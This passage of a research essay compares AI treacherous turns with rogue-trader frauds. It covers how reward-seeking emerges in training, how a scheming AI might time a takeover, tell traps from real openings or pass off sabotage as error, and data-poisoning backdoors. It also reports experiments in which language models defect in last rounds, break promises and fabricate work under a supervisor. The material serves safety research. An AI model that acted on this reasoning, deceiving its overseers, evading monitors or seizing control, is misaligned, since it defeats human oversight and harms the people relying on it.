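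The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, even if it is rare at the start. Suppose training lasts 200 rounds, and each round on one kind of task multiplies the odds of using a skill specific to that task by 1.5. Thinking about the grader helps with every task, but each round multiplies its odds by only 1.05. If all the rounds use one kind of task, the odds of using the specific skill grow far more. If they are spread evenly over fifty kinds, each specific skill gets four rounds and its odds grow about fivefold, while the odds of thinking about the grader grow more than 17,000-fold.

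This argument supports patient reward-seeking as much as the impatient kind, since both work on every task. Redwood Research gives a reason to expect more of the impatient kind. A model that wants a high score seeks one directly, while a long-term schemer first has to reason that a high score will serve its other goals. Training has also only ever rewarded the fairly immediate results of a model's actions. It is hard to say how much these considerations matter, because a model capable of planning a takeover could presumably manage the extra reasoning step easily.

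Developers can also use reinforcement learning to encourage traits they want. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic situations, rewarding beneficial conduct. The models improved on dozens of tests, including tests outside the areas covered in training, and the gains persisted when people tried to undermine them. This is encouraging, but a model that had only become better at guessing what graders want might improve on many of the same tests. Applying the contrasting-beliefs method to these models would help show whether they had acquired the intended traits or only learned to guess what graders want.

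## Rogue traders, long-running frauds and departing sellers

In the models discussed so far, an agent either betrays trust once, in the open, or cheats repeatedly while observers slowly come to doubt it. In some of the best-documented human frauds, the offender instead broke the rules in secret for years while keeping or even improving an excellent reputation, then lost it within days.

### Nick Leeson at Barings

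Barings was a London merchant bank with a history of more than 230 years. In 1992 it sent Nick Leeson, then in his mid-twenties, to run its futures business in Singapore. A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. When the same contract on Japanese shares had slightly different prices in Singapore and Osaka, Leeson was supposed to buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. This carried almost no risk, because a general rise or fall in the market made no difference to the bank. Instead, he bet on which way Japanese markets would move, lost money almost from the start, and hid the losses in an account numbered 88888. He opened the account in July 1992, according to Outlook's *Lessons From Leeson*, which describes an investigation for Singapore's finance minister.

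The table gives figures from the official British inquiry, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reproduces them.

| Period | Profit that Leeson reported | Actual result | Total hidden loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | −£21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | −£185 million | £208 million |
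| January and February 1995 | £18.6 million | −£619 million | £827 million |

Nick Leeson's hidden loss grew ninefold in 1994 and fourfold in the next two months. Davis (1995) notes in *Instead of biting the bullet and accepting the loss, Nick Leeson doubled* that £547 million of the loss came in the last three weeks and £144 million on a single day.

Leeson created reported profits by adding to his hidden losses. He traded with himself on the exchange, with account 88888 on one side and the account for his authorised trades on the other. He then had staff record the trades at false prices, so that the authorised account showed a profit and account 88888 showed an equal loss. Five such trades in one week of January 1995 moved a net 2.2 billion yen between the two accounts.

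The profits earned him a great deal of trust. At one point Barings' managers credited him with over 60 per cent of their worldwide derivatives revenue, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Euromoney's *Why Barings was doomed* says good results in 1993 protected him from outside interference, and quotes a description of him as "the blue-eyed boy who could do no wrong". In the first two months of 1995 he reported profits at about four times the previous year's rate, much as the failing startup in an earlier model faked most when it was closest to losing its funding.

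His deception was easier because he ran both the trading and the office that recorded and settled it. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, told Parliament that London sent money to Singapore with no independent check on the requests (Hansard, 1995). Barings apparently believed it was lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of only about £31 million, and its managers did not ask why. The next table, drawn mostly from *Not Just One Man*, lists some of the warnings they had.

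| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 1994 | Internal auditors called Leeson's double role "an excessive concentration of powers" | He kept all four duties that they wanted him to give up |
| From November 1994 | His requests for dollars usually split evenly between clients and the bank itself, which real trading would hardly ever produce | London paid, and the group treasurer put it down to poor bookkeeping |
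| 11 January 1995 | The Singapore exchange complained of a shortfall of about $116 million in account 88888 | A manager let Leeson draft the reply |
| 27 January 1995 | The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, asked about Barings' positions | Managers assumed that matching trades cancelled the risk |
| Early 1995 | Outside auditors could not account for about $83 million | Leeson invented a deal to explain it and forged the papers |

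The London inquiry blamed all this on failed controls and confused management. The Singapore investigators were more suspicious. In the passages Outlook quotes, they argue that the managers could have stayed unaware of the account only if they had "persistently shut themselves from the truth".

An earthquake in the Japanese city of Kobe on 17 January 1995 began the final phase. Leeson had sold thousands of options that would be profitable if the Japanese share index stayed near its recent level, but the index fell. He then bought futures that would gain if it recovered, and by 22 February he held about 61,000 of them. As the market kept falling, the exchange demanded cash to cover the losses. Barings' offices in London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million by the end of 1994. They sent another $835 million in the next two months, although the bank's capital was only about $615 million.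 Leeson fled, and staff found account 88888 within hours of realising he had gone. Barings collapsed on 26 February.

The bank might have survived if someone had discovered the losses two months earlier, at the end of 1994. The Reserve Bank of Australia points out that they then stood at £208 million, well below the group's recorded capital of about £350 million.

Account 88888 was conclusive evidence, and the Singapore office regularly sent London a file containing its details. The Osaka exchange also published Leeson's positions there every week. Rival traders saw exactly how large they were but assumed that he held the opposite position elsewhere. His reputation stayed high because people either didn't look at the evidence or misread it, not because monitoring was noisy in the sense of the reputation models. When they finally examined the account, his reputation collapsed at once, as it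 would have under perfect monitoring.

### How concealment can force an ending

A trader who hides a loss has to make up the money without anyone noticing. They can try to win it back with a larger bet or find the money elsewhere.

Suppose a trader hides a loss of 1 and makes an even-odds bet large enough to recover it. If the bet wins, the loss disappears. If it fails, the hidden loss is 2, and the trader bets 2, and so on. The bank runs out of money when the loss reaches 64, which takes six failures in a row, a 1 in 64 chance. The average loss is still 1, so the trader has exchanged a small certain loss for a small chance of a disaster. A trader who does this fifty times has a 54 per cent chance of ruining the bank.

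A trader may prefer the gamble because the punishment does not grow in proportion to the loss. Suppose the penalty for exposure at the limit, counting lost pay, disgrace and prison, is 10, and the penalty for admitting the loss earlier is 3. With a hidden loss of 32, one more bet has an even chance of exposure, so its expected penalty is 5 and the trader confesses. At every smaller loss the trader bets again, because each bet has an even chance of making a confession unnecessary. Reducing the penalty for confessing from 3 to 1 would not make the trader confess earlier. For that, the penalty for admitting a loss has to more than double each time the loss doubles.

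Leeson told Treasury Today that the first time he did something like this, he did not expect to survive more than two days, and that he gained confidence as nobody found it. He was probably not following a calculation as neat as this one, but he kept raising the stakes to recover his losses, and each increase made an honest admission harder.

Finding new money only postpones the problem if the hidden gap keeps growing. An investment manager might hold 100 of clients' money, earn nothing on it, and tell them it is earning 10 per cent a year. If clients withdraw their supposed gains, the cash runs out after ten years, while their statements still show a balance of 100. To keep the cash at 100, the manager needs new deposits equal to the withdrawals. But those deposits also appear to earn 10 per cent, so the new money required rises from 10 in the first year to 67 in the twenty-first.

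Bernard Madoff, a New York investment manager, ran a scheme of this kind from at least the early 1990s. It ended in December 2008, after clients asked for about $7 billion back during the financial crisis and he could not pay. The inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints about his business since 1992. Its staff had carried out three examinations and two investigations without uncovering the fraud.

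A person can hide losses for a long time by selling assets that no one checks. Toshihide Iguchi, a bond trader at the New York branch of Japan's Daiwa Bank, covered his losses for eleven years by selling securities in the bank's care and forging the records. He ended the fraud himself in 1995 by confessing in a letter to the bank's president. By then the losses had reached about $1.1 billion.

### A missing phone call and a hidden profit

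John Rusnak traded currencies at Allfirst, a Baltimore bank owned by Allied Irish Banks. Promontory Financial Group investigated his losses for the two banks' directors. Its *Report to the Boards of Allied Irish Banks, p.l.c., Allfirst Financial Inc* (2002) found that the losses grew from $90 million at the end of 1999 to $301 million a year later and $674 million at the end of 2001.

Rusnak hid his losses behind pairs of imaginary options. He recorded selling one option to a bank in Asia and buying another from it at the same price, so no money needed to change hands. The option he had supposedly sold expired the same day and came off the books, while the other stayed there for weeks as a valuable asset, and he replaced it when it was due to expire. In 2001 his managers told him to use less of the bank's money, so he raised $300 million by selling five real options that were in effect loans.

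Rusnak's fraud ended before he ran out of money. In December 2001 a supervisor noticed that two trades on an employee's desk had no confirmations from the other bank, and asked for them. At the end of January the supervisor found that the employee was still not getting confirmations, and had him call the Asian banks. They either had no record of the options or did not trade such options. Rusnak produced twelve written confirmations, which he had forged on his computer and kept in a file labelled "fake docs". When the staff insisted on confirming the trades by telephone, he stopped coming to work.

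Throughout this period, the bank's policy required staff to confirm every trade. The employee skipped the Asian trades because no cash changed hands and, it seems, because calling Asia meant working at night. Rusnak's direct supervisor was also reluctant to press the matter, and warned the staff that if Rusnak left, losing his profitable trading would force job cuts in their department.

An abrupt collapse therefore doesn't require a large debt, because it can also happen when conclusive evidence exists but people seldom collect it. Rusnak's reputation stayed intact for as long as nobody made a telephone call, and was destroyed by the first one. His growing losses had also made a check more likely, since the bank's treasurer had begun to worry about the size of his trading and had already ordered an end to it.

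Jérôme Kerviel's case is harder to explain by hidden debt. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the French bank's internal investigation, found that Kerviel, one of its traders, began making unauthorised bets in 2005 and made enormous ones from March 2007. By the end of that year he was hiding a profit of about €1.5 billion, which he could not report without revealing the bets that had produced it. Although he had no loss to recover, between 2 and 18 January 2008 he built up a €49 billion bet that share prices would rise. The bank discovered it on 20 January and lost €6.4 billion closing it, or €4.9 billion after the earlier profit.

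Kerviel still had to work constantly to hide his trading. He had to cancel false trades before anyone asked the supposed other party to confirm them, then replace them with new ones. Société Générale identified 947 false trades that hid the risk he was taking. He therefore had more and more to keep hidden, but this did not force him to make the last bet. He seems to have made it because the earlier ones had worked and no one had stopped him.

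### Ordinary workplace fraud

Rogue traders are rare, and their losses are exceptional. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) collects more typical cases of people stealing from or deceiving their employers. Its latest report, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. The table combines figures from two summaries, Porte Brown's *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends* and Professional Security's *fraud red flags and losses*.

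| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median duration | 12 months |
| Frauds that lasted less than six months | One third |
| Frauds that lasted more than five years | 5% |
| Median loss, all cases | $104,000 |
| Median loss if caught within six months | $40,000 |
| Median loss if it lasted more than five years | $1.12 million |
| Frauds that came to light after a tip | 43%, with over half of the tips from employees |

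Longer frauds cost more, but perhaps only in proportion to their length. If the short ones typically lasted three months and the long ones seven years, both cost about $13,000 a month. Those durations are guesses, and people who steal for years may differ from those who get caught quickly. Still, the figures don't show the steep growth of Leeson's and Rusnak's losses. One likely reason is that about 90 per cent of the cases involved the theft or misuse of an organisation's assets, according to the accounting firm PBMares. An employee who steals $1,000 a month and spends it has to hide the theft in the books, but does not have to win the money back.

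The durations also give a rough idea of the hazard rate. If every fraud had the same 5.6 per cent chance of discovery each month, half would last more than a year, as they do in the report. About 29 per cent would last less than six months and 3 per cent more than five years, close to the actual 33 and 5 per cent. So a fraud that has lasted a year seems roughly as likely to be discovered in the next month as a new one. Under noisy monitoring, the risk should rise as evidence builds up. It may rise for each offender but not in the overall rate, because careless offenders get caught early and the careful ones remain.

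Tips expose a large share of frauds, which suggests that many are discovered because someone happens to see or hear of the misconduct itself. Such discoveries are more like the discovery of Rusnak's missing confirmations than a customer's gradual loss of faith after a series of bad results.

### Sellers who leave eBay

Sellers on the auction site eBay are more like the agents in the reputation models. Buyers rate them in public, and a seller can leave at any time without hidden losses to explain. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed a panel of sellers and found that a seller's first negative rating turned weekly sales growth of 5 per cent into a weekly decline of 8 per cent. If those rates lasted ten weeks, sales that would have risen by 63 per cent would fall by 57 per cent.

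Later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first and had much less effect on sales. Sellers would produce this pattern if they protected a spotless record and made less effort after losing it, as in the earlier model where observers learn only from bad news. Buyers may also complain more readily once someone else has.

Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have decided to leave and then used up their reputations by sending poor goods or none. Others may have neglected a business they were about to close, and others may have left because of the bad ratings. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation applies. All three differ from Leeson's case, because the seller's reputation declines before the end and the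 seller can decide when to leave.

### What carries over to AI

The human cases have a serious selection problem, because the famous frauds are the ones that failed. In the doubling example, 63 traders recover their losses for every one who ruins a bank, and nobody hears of the 63. Rusnak recovered some of his losses in late 1999 and reduced his false options for a few months. If he had recovered all of them and stopped, probably nobody would have investigated. The fraud examiners' report also covers only cases that someone investigated and closed. We can use these records to study how discovered frauds end, but not to estimate how many are never discovered.

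The traders also do not seem to have been planning a final betrayal. The Barings inquiry could not determine Leeson's motives, partly because he declined to cooperate. *Bank of England offloads blame for Barings collapse* reports that Eddie George, then Governor of the Bank of England, called his conduct "a premeditated thing". But George also said there was no evidence that Leeson had gained personally from the dealing, according to The Herald, although Barings had planned to pay him a large bonus. Société Générale found no sign that Kerviel had taken money for himself, and Promontory Financial Group noted that Rusnak seemed to live within his reported pay. All three apparently wanted to look successful and earn the resulting bonuses. They resemble an AI system pursuing a good score on its current task more than one waiting for a chance to seize control.

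It is also unclear what the AI equivalent of the debt would be. An AI that slightly slants its advice to millions of people gains influence without creating a shortfall it has to hide. It could stop at any time, or continue at the same rate, without needing ever larger distortions to cover up the earlier ones. Other misconduct does create something like a debt. If an AI falsified an experiment, later experiments that built on the result would disagree with it unless the AI falsified those too. If it diverted computing power, it would have to explain the cost every month.

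Hidden evidence can accumulate even without a debt. Suppose an AI leaves flaws in software that it plans to use later, each flaw has a 0.1 per cent chance per month of being discovered, and the discovery of any one would expose the AI. Ten flaws make a monthly hazard of about 1 per cent, and fifty make one of nearly 5 per cent. If the AI's chance of a successful takeover is growing by 3 per cent a month, then under the timing rule from the previous section it should wait if it has left ten flaws and act at once if it has left fifty. Here too, gradual misconduct ends abruptly, but the AI chooses when, whereas the timing of Leeson's collapse depended largely on his creditors and the Japanese market.

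The trader's reason for gambling may apply to AI more directly than the debt does. If developers would retrain or withdraw an AI for any serious misconduct, however limited, being caught is about as bad for the AI after a small offence as after a large one. It then has little reason to admit the small offence and, if it expects to be caught anyway, little to lose by attempting a larger one. Developers could give it a reason to stop early by responding much more mildly to a small offence that it admitted, provided that the AI cared about the difference and believed they would do so.

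## Which pattern AI systems fit, by structure and by experiment

Developers can copy an AI system and watch what the copy does in situations that appear unmonitored, which a bank cannot do with a trader. They can also run thousands of copies at once, retrain them all after one incident and replace them within months. These abilities affect a flagrant act, such as an AI copying itself to outside computers, differently from a small lapse in the quality of its work.

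| Feature of deployment | Effect on flagrant acts | Effect on small lapses in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Copies share one reputation | One exposed act may discredit every copy, which favours restraint | Overseers who keep separate records may each see too few lapses to notice |
| Overseers can rerun the AI and stage tempting situations | The AI has to tell real openings from staged ones, which favours waiting | Repetition exposes lapses in work that people can judge |
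| Detection leads to retraining | A failed attempt may be the last, which favours waiting for good odds | Training removes the lapses that people recognise and may leave the rest |
| New versions arrive within months | The AI has little time, which favours hurry unless its successors share its goals | Small gains now may be worth more than a large gain that comes too late |
| Outputs are numerous and hard to judge | A few acts stand out however many outputs there are | Bad work looks like honest error |

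### Copies, repeated runs and traps

An AI with many copies would find it hard to keep a plan secret. If each copy has a one in 100,000 chance per day of doing something flagrant that people notice, a single copy would typically last for centuries before giving itself away. But with 10,000 copies running, the chance that at least one gives itself away is about 10 per cent on the first day and 95 per cent within a month. A sudden betrayal that depends on every copy waiting therefore requires each one to hold back extremely reliably.

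*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that if an AI schemes inconsistently, the threat is confined to particular deployments and is easier to deal with. If only one copy in a hundred schemed, for example, the copies would be poorly placed to coordinate a betrayal and quite likely to provide an early warning.

Repeated runs help most with work that people can judge. Suppose honest mistakes spoil 1 per cent of an AI's attempts at some task, and it deliberately spoils another 2 per cent. One bad result is weak evidence of sabotage. But in 1,000 runs, an honest system would fail about 10 times, give or take 3, and this one about 30 times. Overseers need to know how often an honest system of the same ability would fail, and they have to be able to recognise failures. The AI must also be unable to tell the repeated runs from real work, or it could behave better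 in them.

Overseers can also set traps by staging what looks like a chance to escape or take over. In an earlier example, success was worth 100 to the AI and failure was worth −20. If the AI has nothing else to gain by waiting, it should act when its chance of success is above one in six. If it would succeed at four in five real opportunities and no staged ones, it should act only if it thinks more than about 21 per cent of apparent opportunities are real. Four traps for every real opportunity would therefore be enough to deter it.

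A trap can therefore prevent a betrayal without revealing that the AI wanted one. It catches AIs that reason badly about traps, while more careful ones leave it alone, as an honest AI would. Carlsmith sees a benefit in this caution, because schemers that wait for an extremely obvious opportunity may do so much useful safety work in the meantime that the opportunity never comes.

Looking inside an AI might get around the problem, but inspection has worked better on small models than on large ones. In TrojAI, a programme run by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, several teams searched models for behaviour that someone had planted. Such behaviour lies dormant until a particular trigger appears, much as a planned betrayal would until a real opportunity came. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that statistical checks of a model's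 internal numbers worked best on small models. The other main method, working backwards to find the trigger, was more powerful but needed far more computation. They judge traditional detection infeasible for large language models, which accept an enormous range of inputs. Even when the teams found a planted behaviour, they couldn't be certain of removing it completely.

Monitoring is closer to perfect for flagrant acts than for the quality of work, where it is noisy. If an AI copies itself to an outside server, a log can record it, and bad luck is not a plausible explanation. If it writes a mediocre safety test, reviewers may be unable to tell whether it was dishonest, careless or not capable enough, and they have thousands of other outputs to check. An AI could have reason to follow both patterns at once. It could avoid flagrant acts until it was ready for a single large attempt, while doing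 slack or slightly harmful work wherever people have trouble judging the results.

Flagrant acts still go unnoticed if nobody reads the log, as the cases of Leeson and Rusnak suggest. A well-meaning AI might also overstep its authority because it misunderstood an instruction. The more often that happens, the less people can infer about an AI's goals from a flagrant act, and the easier it is for a strategic AI to pass off a failed betrayal as a mistake.

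### Betrayal with and without a plan

In the planned kind of betrayal, which Carlsmith calls strategic, an AI with long-term goals plays along in training until it has a good enough chance of gaining power. This takes extra reasoning, because the AI has to work out that it should play along and then keep checking whether the time has come, while people try to fool it with traps. If it also undermines them early, it needs excuses and cover stories that stay consistent under questioning. Carlsmith imagines a network that can take at most 10,000 steps in a row on each input and uses ten of them to decide to play along, which is about 0.1 per cent of the computation it could have used on the task. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, but guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs one advantage such an AI might have in training, that its goals can be simpler. Developers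 could increase the disadvantage by putting models under time pressure.

Carlsmith nevertheless puts the chance that training produces a schemer at roughly 25 per cent, assuming the AI pursues goals and understands its own situation. His main reason is that many different long-term goals could lead an AI to scheme.

On a rival view, an AI may turn on people suddenly without having planned to, a possibility Carlsmith also allows for. It might have more time to think than it had in any test and conclude that its values call for something other than obedience. Or it might face a new kind of situation, such as its first real chance to take power, and discover that it wants to take it.

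To an observer, such an AI is more like a government that changes type than like a strategic agent. Its good record is sincere, and an inspection before the change would find no plan. Tests could trigger the change, but only if they included its cause. If the change required ten hours of uninterrupted thought, even 10,000 one-hour tests would not produce it.

An AI that plans to betray people waits for more authority because authority improves its odds. If an AI has no such plan, the new experience of being promoted could itself lead it to betray people. Both kinds of AI might do so soon after gaining power, so the timing alone would not be enough to tell them apart.

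The two views also differ on how much warning people would get. If copies without a plan changed their minds independently, some would do so early, and people could learn from those cases. But a shared cause, such as a news event they all read about or one copy's argument that persuaded the others, could change many copies' minds at once.

### A known last round

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "last-mile betrayal" for an agent that builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. Researchers can look for a simple version in games with a known last round, after which other players can no longer retaliate.

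In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 language models played 38 games. Ten of the games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, tested cooperation. The prompt gave the history of play, the current round number and the total number of rounds, and labelled the options with neutral letters. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

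| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 41% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 57% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 games in round 9 and in none of them in round 10. Affonso ran only one trial of each combination of game and opponent for the strongest models, but the drop is unlikely to be chance. If the model's true rate of cooperation in the last round were 5 per cent, the chance of it never cooperating in 61 games would be about 4 per cent.

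Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 40 of 72 games in round 9 and 41 in round 10, so it seems not to have played differently in the last round. Its cooperation rate of 57 per cent depends as much on its opponents as on the model, because the strongest models played only against scripted opponents, some of which always defected. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after an opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after one had defected.

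Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost equally often in round 9 but behaved completely differently in round 10. An overseer who judged them by their choices in round 9 would have had no warning. Their written reasoning might have been more useful, since Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation up to round 9, then switched to writing about strategy and defection in round 10.

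Affonso compares Gemini's play to the 1982 reputation equilibrium, but Gemini 3 Pro played against scripted opponents, which have no beliefs about a player's type and so could not be misled. In the standard version of the game, players earn 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Over ten rounds against an opponent that copies the player's last move, cooperating throughout earns 30 points, defecting only in the last round earns 32, and always defecting earns 14. Gemini 3 Pro may have just worked out the best reply to a partner that retaliates. Gemini 3 Flash, which also played against other language models, showed a similar sharp drop in cooperation at the end.

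The game also made the last round unusually obvious. An AI at work might be told its retirement date, but it would rarely be told before every task how many remained. Defecting for two extra points shows that a model can recognise the end of a relationship. Because the points had no value outside the game, the defection is much weaker evidence about whether the model would betray people for something it wanted.

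Cooperation also changed between versions. Over all rounds, it fell from 50 per cent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 per cent in GPT-5 Mini, but rose from 8 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash. In the last round, it rose from 32 per cent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59 per cent in Sonnet 4.6. People who carry their trust over from one version of a product to the next may therefore be trusting an agent that behaves quite differently. For the same reason, these figures are a poor guide to models released since the study.

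Some models may keep cooperating because they can't plan for the end. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Groups of four played a ten-round game in which each player received 20 tokens per round and could put some in a shared pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 to every player, so a contributor lost 0.6 on each token, although the group as a whole gained.

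In earlier experiments with people, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, or about 8 tokens over the game. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. When Teo made the final round explicit, the 32-billion-parameter model kept contributing its usual amount in all settings but one, and Teo treats that exception as noise. The model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, so it responded to the kind of game but did not reason backwards from the last round.

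Teo suggests that last-round defection may be an ability that only more capable models have. If so, successive models could behave well for years before later ones began to defect in the last round, even if their goals were no worse. An overseer who had concluded from weaker models that late betrayal doesn't happen would be badly prepared for the stronger ones.

### Promises over ten rounds

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied whether models keep promises that nobody can enforce. In each round, five agents wrote a private plan, publicly announced what they would do, and then chose an action. The agents then saw everyone's announcements and actions, gave each other trust scores from 1 to 5, and carried those scores into the next round. GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 played six games, with 20 repetitions of ten rounds for each combination.

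When all five agents were the same model, the share of broken promises followed four patterns over time.

| Pattern | Example | Promises broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steady and high | GPT-5.2 sharing a restaurant bill | 90–100% in every round |
| Quick move to honesty | Claude Opus 4.6 sharing a restaurant bill | 100% in the first round, 6% in the second, then 12–28% |
| Slow decline | Llama 4 Maverick in a game where the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 72% in the first round, falling to 10% |
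| Increase | GPT-5.2 in a game where one player must bear a cost or all lose | 10% in the first round, 33–38% by the fifth, then still high |

None of these patterns is a long honest run that ends in one betrayal, even though the agents could see every action. Claude Opus 4.6 did roughly the reverse in the restaurant game, breaking every promise at first and most often keeping its word later. Shi and colleagues suggest that it may have learned that deception led to poor results, or may only have responded to changes in the prompt.

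Broken promises were not always harmful. The Llama agents often said they would order an expensive meal but then ordered a cheap one, which saved everybody money.

The private plans suggest that a model can break its word without planning to. In the restaurant game, GPT-5.2 had already planned to break more than 90 per cent of the promises it broke. In the game where one player must bear a cost, the figure was only 4.5 per cent. There it usually planned and announced one action and then chose another, apparently on impulse. The models wrote these plans on request, however, and the plans may not describe what actually produced their choices.

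Mixed groups produced the clearest exploitation. When one Llama agent shared a bill with four Claude agents, it earned an average of 0.02 points per round, while each Claude agent earned 2.62. The gap lasted all ten rounds. The Llama agent believed the others when they announced cheap meals, ordered one itself, and paid a share of their expensive ones. After every round it saw exactly what they had done, but it kept believing them. Exact observation protects observers in the reputation models because they act on what they see, and the Llama agent did not act on what it saw.

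Trust scores could mislead in the other direction too. When Claude and GPT agents shared a bill, they ordered expensive meals in every round. At first, about nine in ten of their announcements were false, but by the fourth round they were announcing their orders truthfully. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0, although they were no more cooperative than before. An overseer's trust in an AI could likewise rise if the AI became more open about its bad conduct without improving it.

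Claude Opus 4.6, the model that kept cooperating in Affonso's last rounds, defected steadily here. This suggests that its cooperation depends on the game and its partners, so it would be a mistake to treat either result as showing the model's type.

The prompts told each agent that it was in "a strategic game" and must maximise its outcome, and asked for a private plan separate from the public message. A model might reasonably take this as permission to bluff, as a person would in poker. The agents also had no memory of earlier games, so the results provide no evidence that a model hides a lasting goal from one situation to the next. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) suggests that some models may gradually learn to keep up a scheming plan without being told to scheme, especially if they know that they will have further opportunities. This is a tentative reading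 of two games and is far from showing that models keep such plans outside them.

### Long tasks under a supervisor

Work under supervision is closer to how people use AI systems. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a consulting job for a start-up, with 14 linked tasks from estimating the market to planning a launch. One language model did the work and another supervised it. Random events, such as missing data or investors threatening to withdraw their money, added pressure. Afterwards, a third model read the record and marked the deceptive passages.

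Xu and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, with 20 runs each. The share of interactions that contained deception ranged from 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 per cent for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3. Most of the deception was fabrication. In a separate test of two models, deception became more common as pressure rose from low to high. At the highest level, GPT-4o deceived less, apparently because the extreme situation led it to remind itself to be honest.

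Deception often began with a small departure from the instructions and, unless the supervisor corrected it, ended in fabrication, a pattern Xu and colleagues call a "chain of deception". Because the tasks built on one another, an invented figure could require further inventions later, as the falsified experiment in the previous section did. In one run, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to include a reference number when citing documents, but the model kept citing them incorrectly while claiming that it had accepted the requirement.

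The supervisor had less trust in the models that deceived more. Its trust in DeepSeek V3 averaged below −0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. But this comparison is between models and does not show how trust in any one of them changed during a run.

The results look more like gradual exploitation than a late betrayal, but the AI models had little reason to protect a reputation. The supervisor could reject work but could not dismiss the model, which received the next task however little the supervisor trusted it. We would expect an AI to make things up to get past the current task if its goals concerned only that task, or if it couldn't do the work and hid that. Letting the supervisor dismiss a model it distrusted would better test whether the model cheats strategically. In the reputation models, an agent that could be dismissed would cheat less, or more carefully, when it had more to lose.

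The simulation more firmly supports the claim that monitoring of quality is noisy. When the auditing model was given everything up to the point it was judging, it found 7.1 per cent more deception than when it was given only the step immediately after each event. Some of the extra cases were false statements made several turns after the event that prompted them, or subtle omissions. Overseers who check each output separately will miss some deception of this kind, however careful they are. The auditor was itself a language model, though, so even its count with the full history is only an estimate.

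### Whether ordinary training produces a treacherous turn

The TrojAI researchers tried to produce a treacherous turn directly. They used reinforcement learning in simple simulated environments, with a signal or a second agent standing in for a human observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would score higher by making such a turn. Ordinary training did not produce a treacherous turn in any of the environments they explored.

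In related experiments, the researchers trained an agent to cross a small grid to a green square while avoiding lava. In some training runs, they added a trigger to what the agent saw and rewarded it for entering the lava instead. The trained agent crossed safely in normal conditions and walked into the lava when the trigger appeared. Reese and colleagues report that similar methods, or training an agent to imitate examples, easily produced behaviour resembling a treacherous turn.

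Such behaviour may have failed to emerge because an agent that learns by trial and error is unlikely to find it. Suppose a plan is rewarded only after ten particular moves, and the agent chooses each move at random from three options. It will find the plan about once in 59,000 attempts. Long before then, it will probably have learned something simpler that is rewarded sooner.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure to explore in small language models. The models had to cross a grid where taking a shortcut was penalized only if a supervisor was present. They quickly learned to take the shortcut and never discovered the safe path around it. An AI that never learns to behave well under supervision misbehaves whether or not the supervisor is present, so its misconduct is easy to see from the start.

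More capable language models may not need to discover a treacherous turn by accident. They can reason about the consequences of waiting before trying it, and their training data may include descriptions of the strategy. The TrojAI result is therefore good evidence that rewarding a turn does not always produce one in a simple agent, but weak evidence about a model that can plan. Turns are also worryingly easy to plant. An attacker who corrupted part of a model's training data could make the model behave well for a long time and then suddenly betray its users when a trigger appeared, even if it had no goals of its own to hide.

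## What failed early attempts reveal under each pattern

A warning shot is a failed or limited harmful act by an AI that reveals a danger before it becomes catastrophic. An AI that exploits trust gradually gives people many small incidents to study, but each could be an honest mistake. One that waits for a single decisive opportunity gives them nothing to study unless it misjudges its chances, although a failed attempt to escape its developer's control would be hard to explain away. (AIs that care only about their current task may also misbehave early, since they have no reason to wait.)

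### How many failures to expect

Suppose misaligned AI systems sometimes attempt a takeover before they are ready, and each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, independent of the others. If q is the chance of success, the expected number of failures before the first success is

(1 − q) / q,

which is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Nine failures sounds like plenty of warning, but the number varies a lot. There is a 10 per cent chance that the first attempt succeeds, and a 52 per cent chance that six failures or fewer come before the first success.

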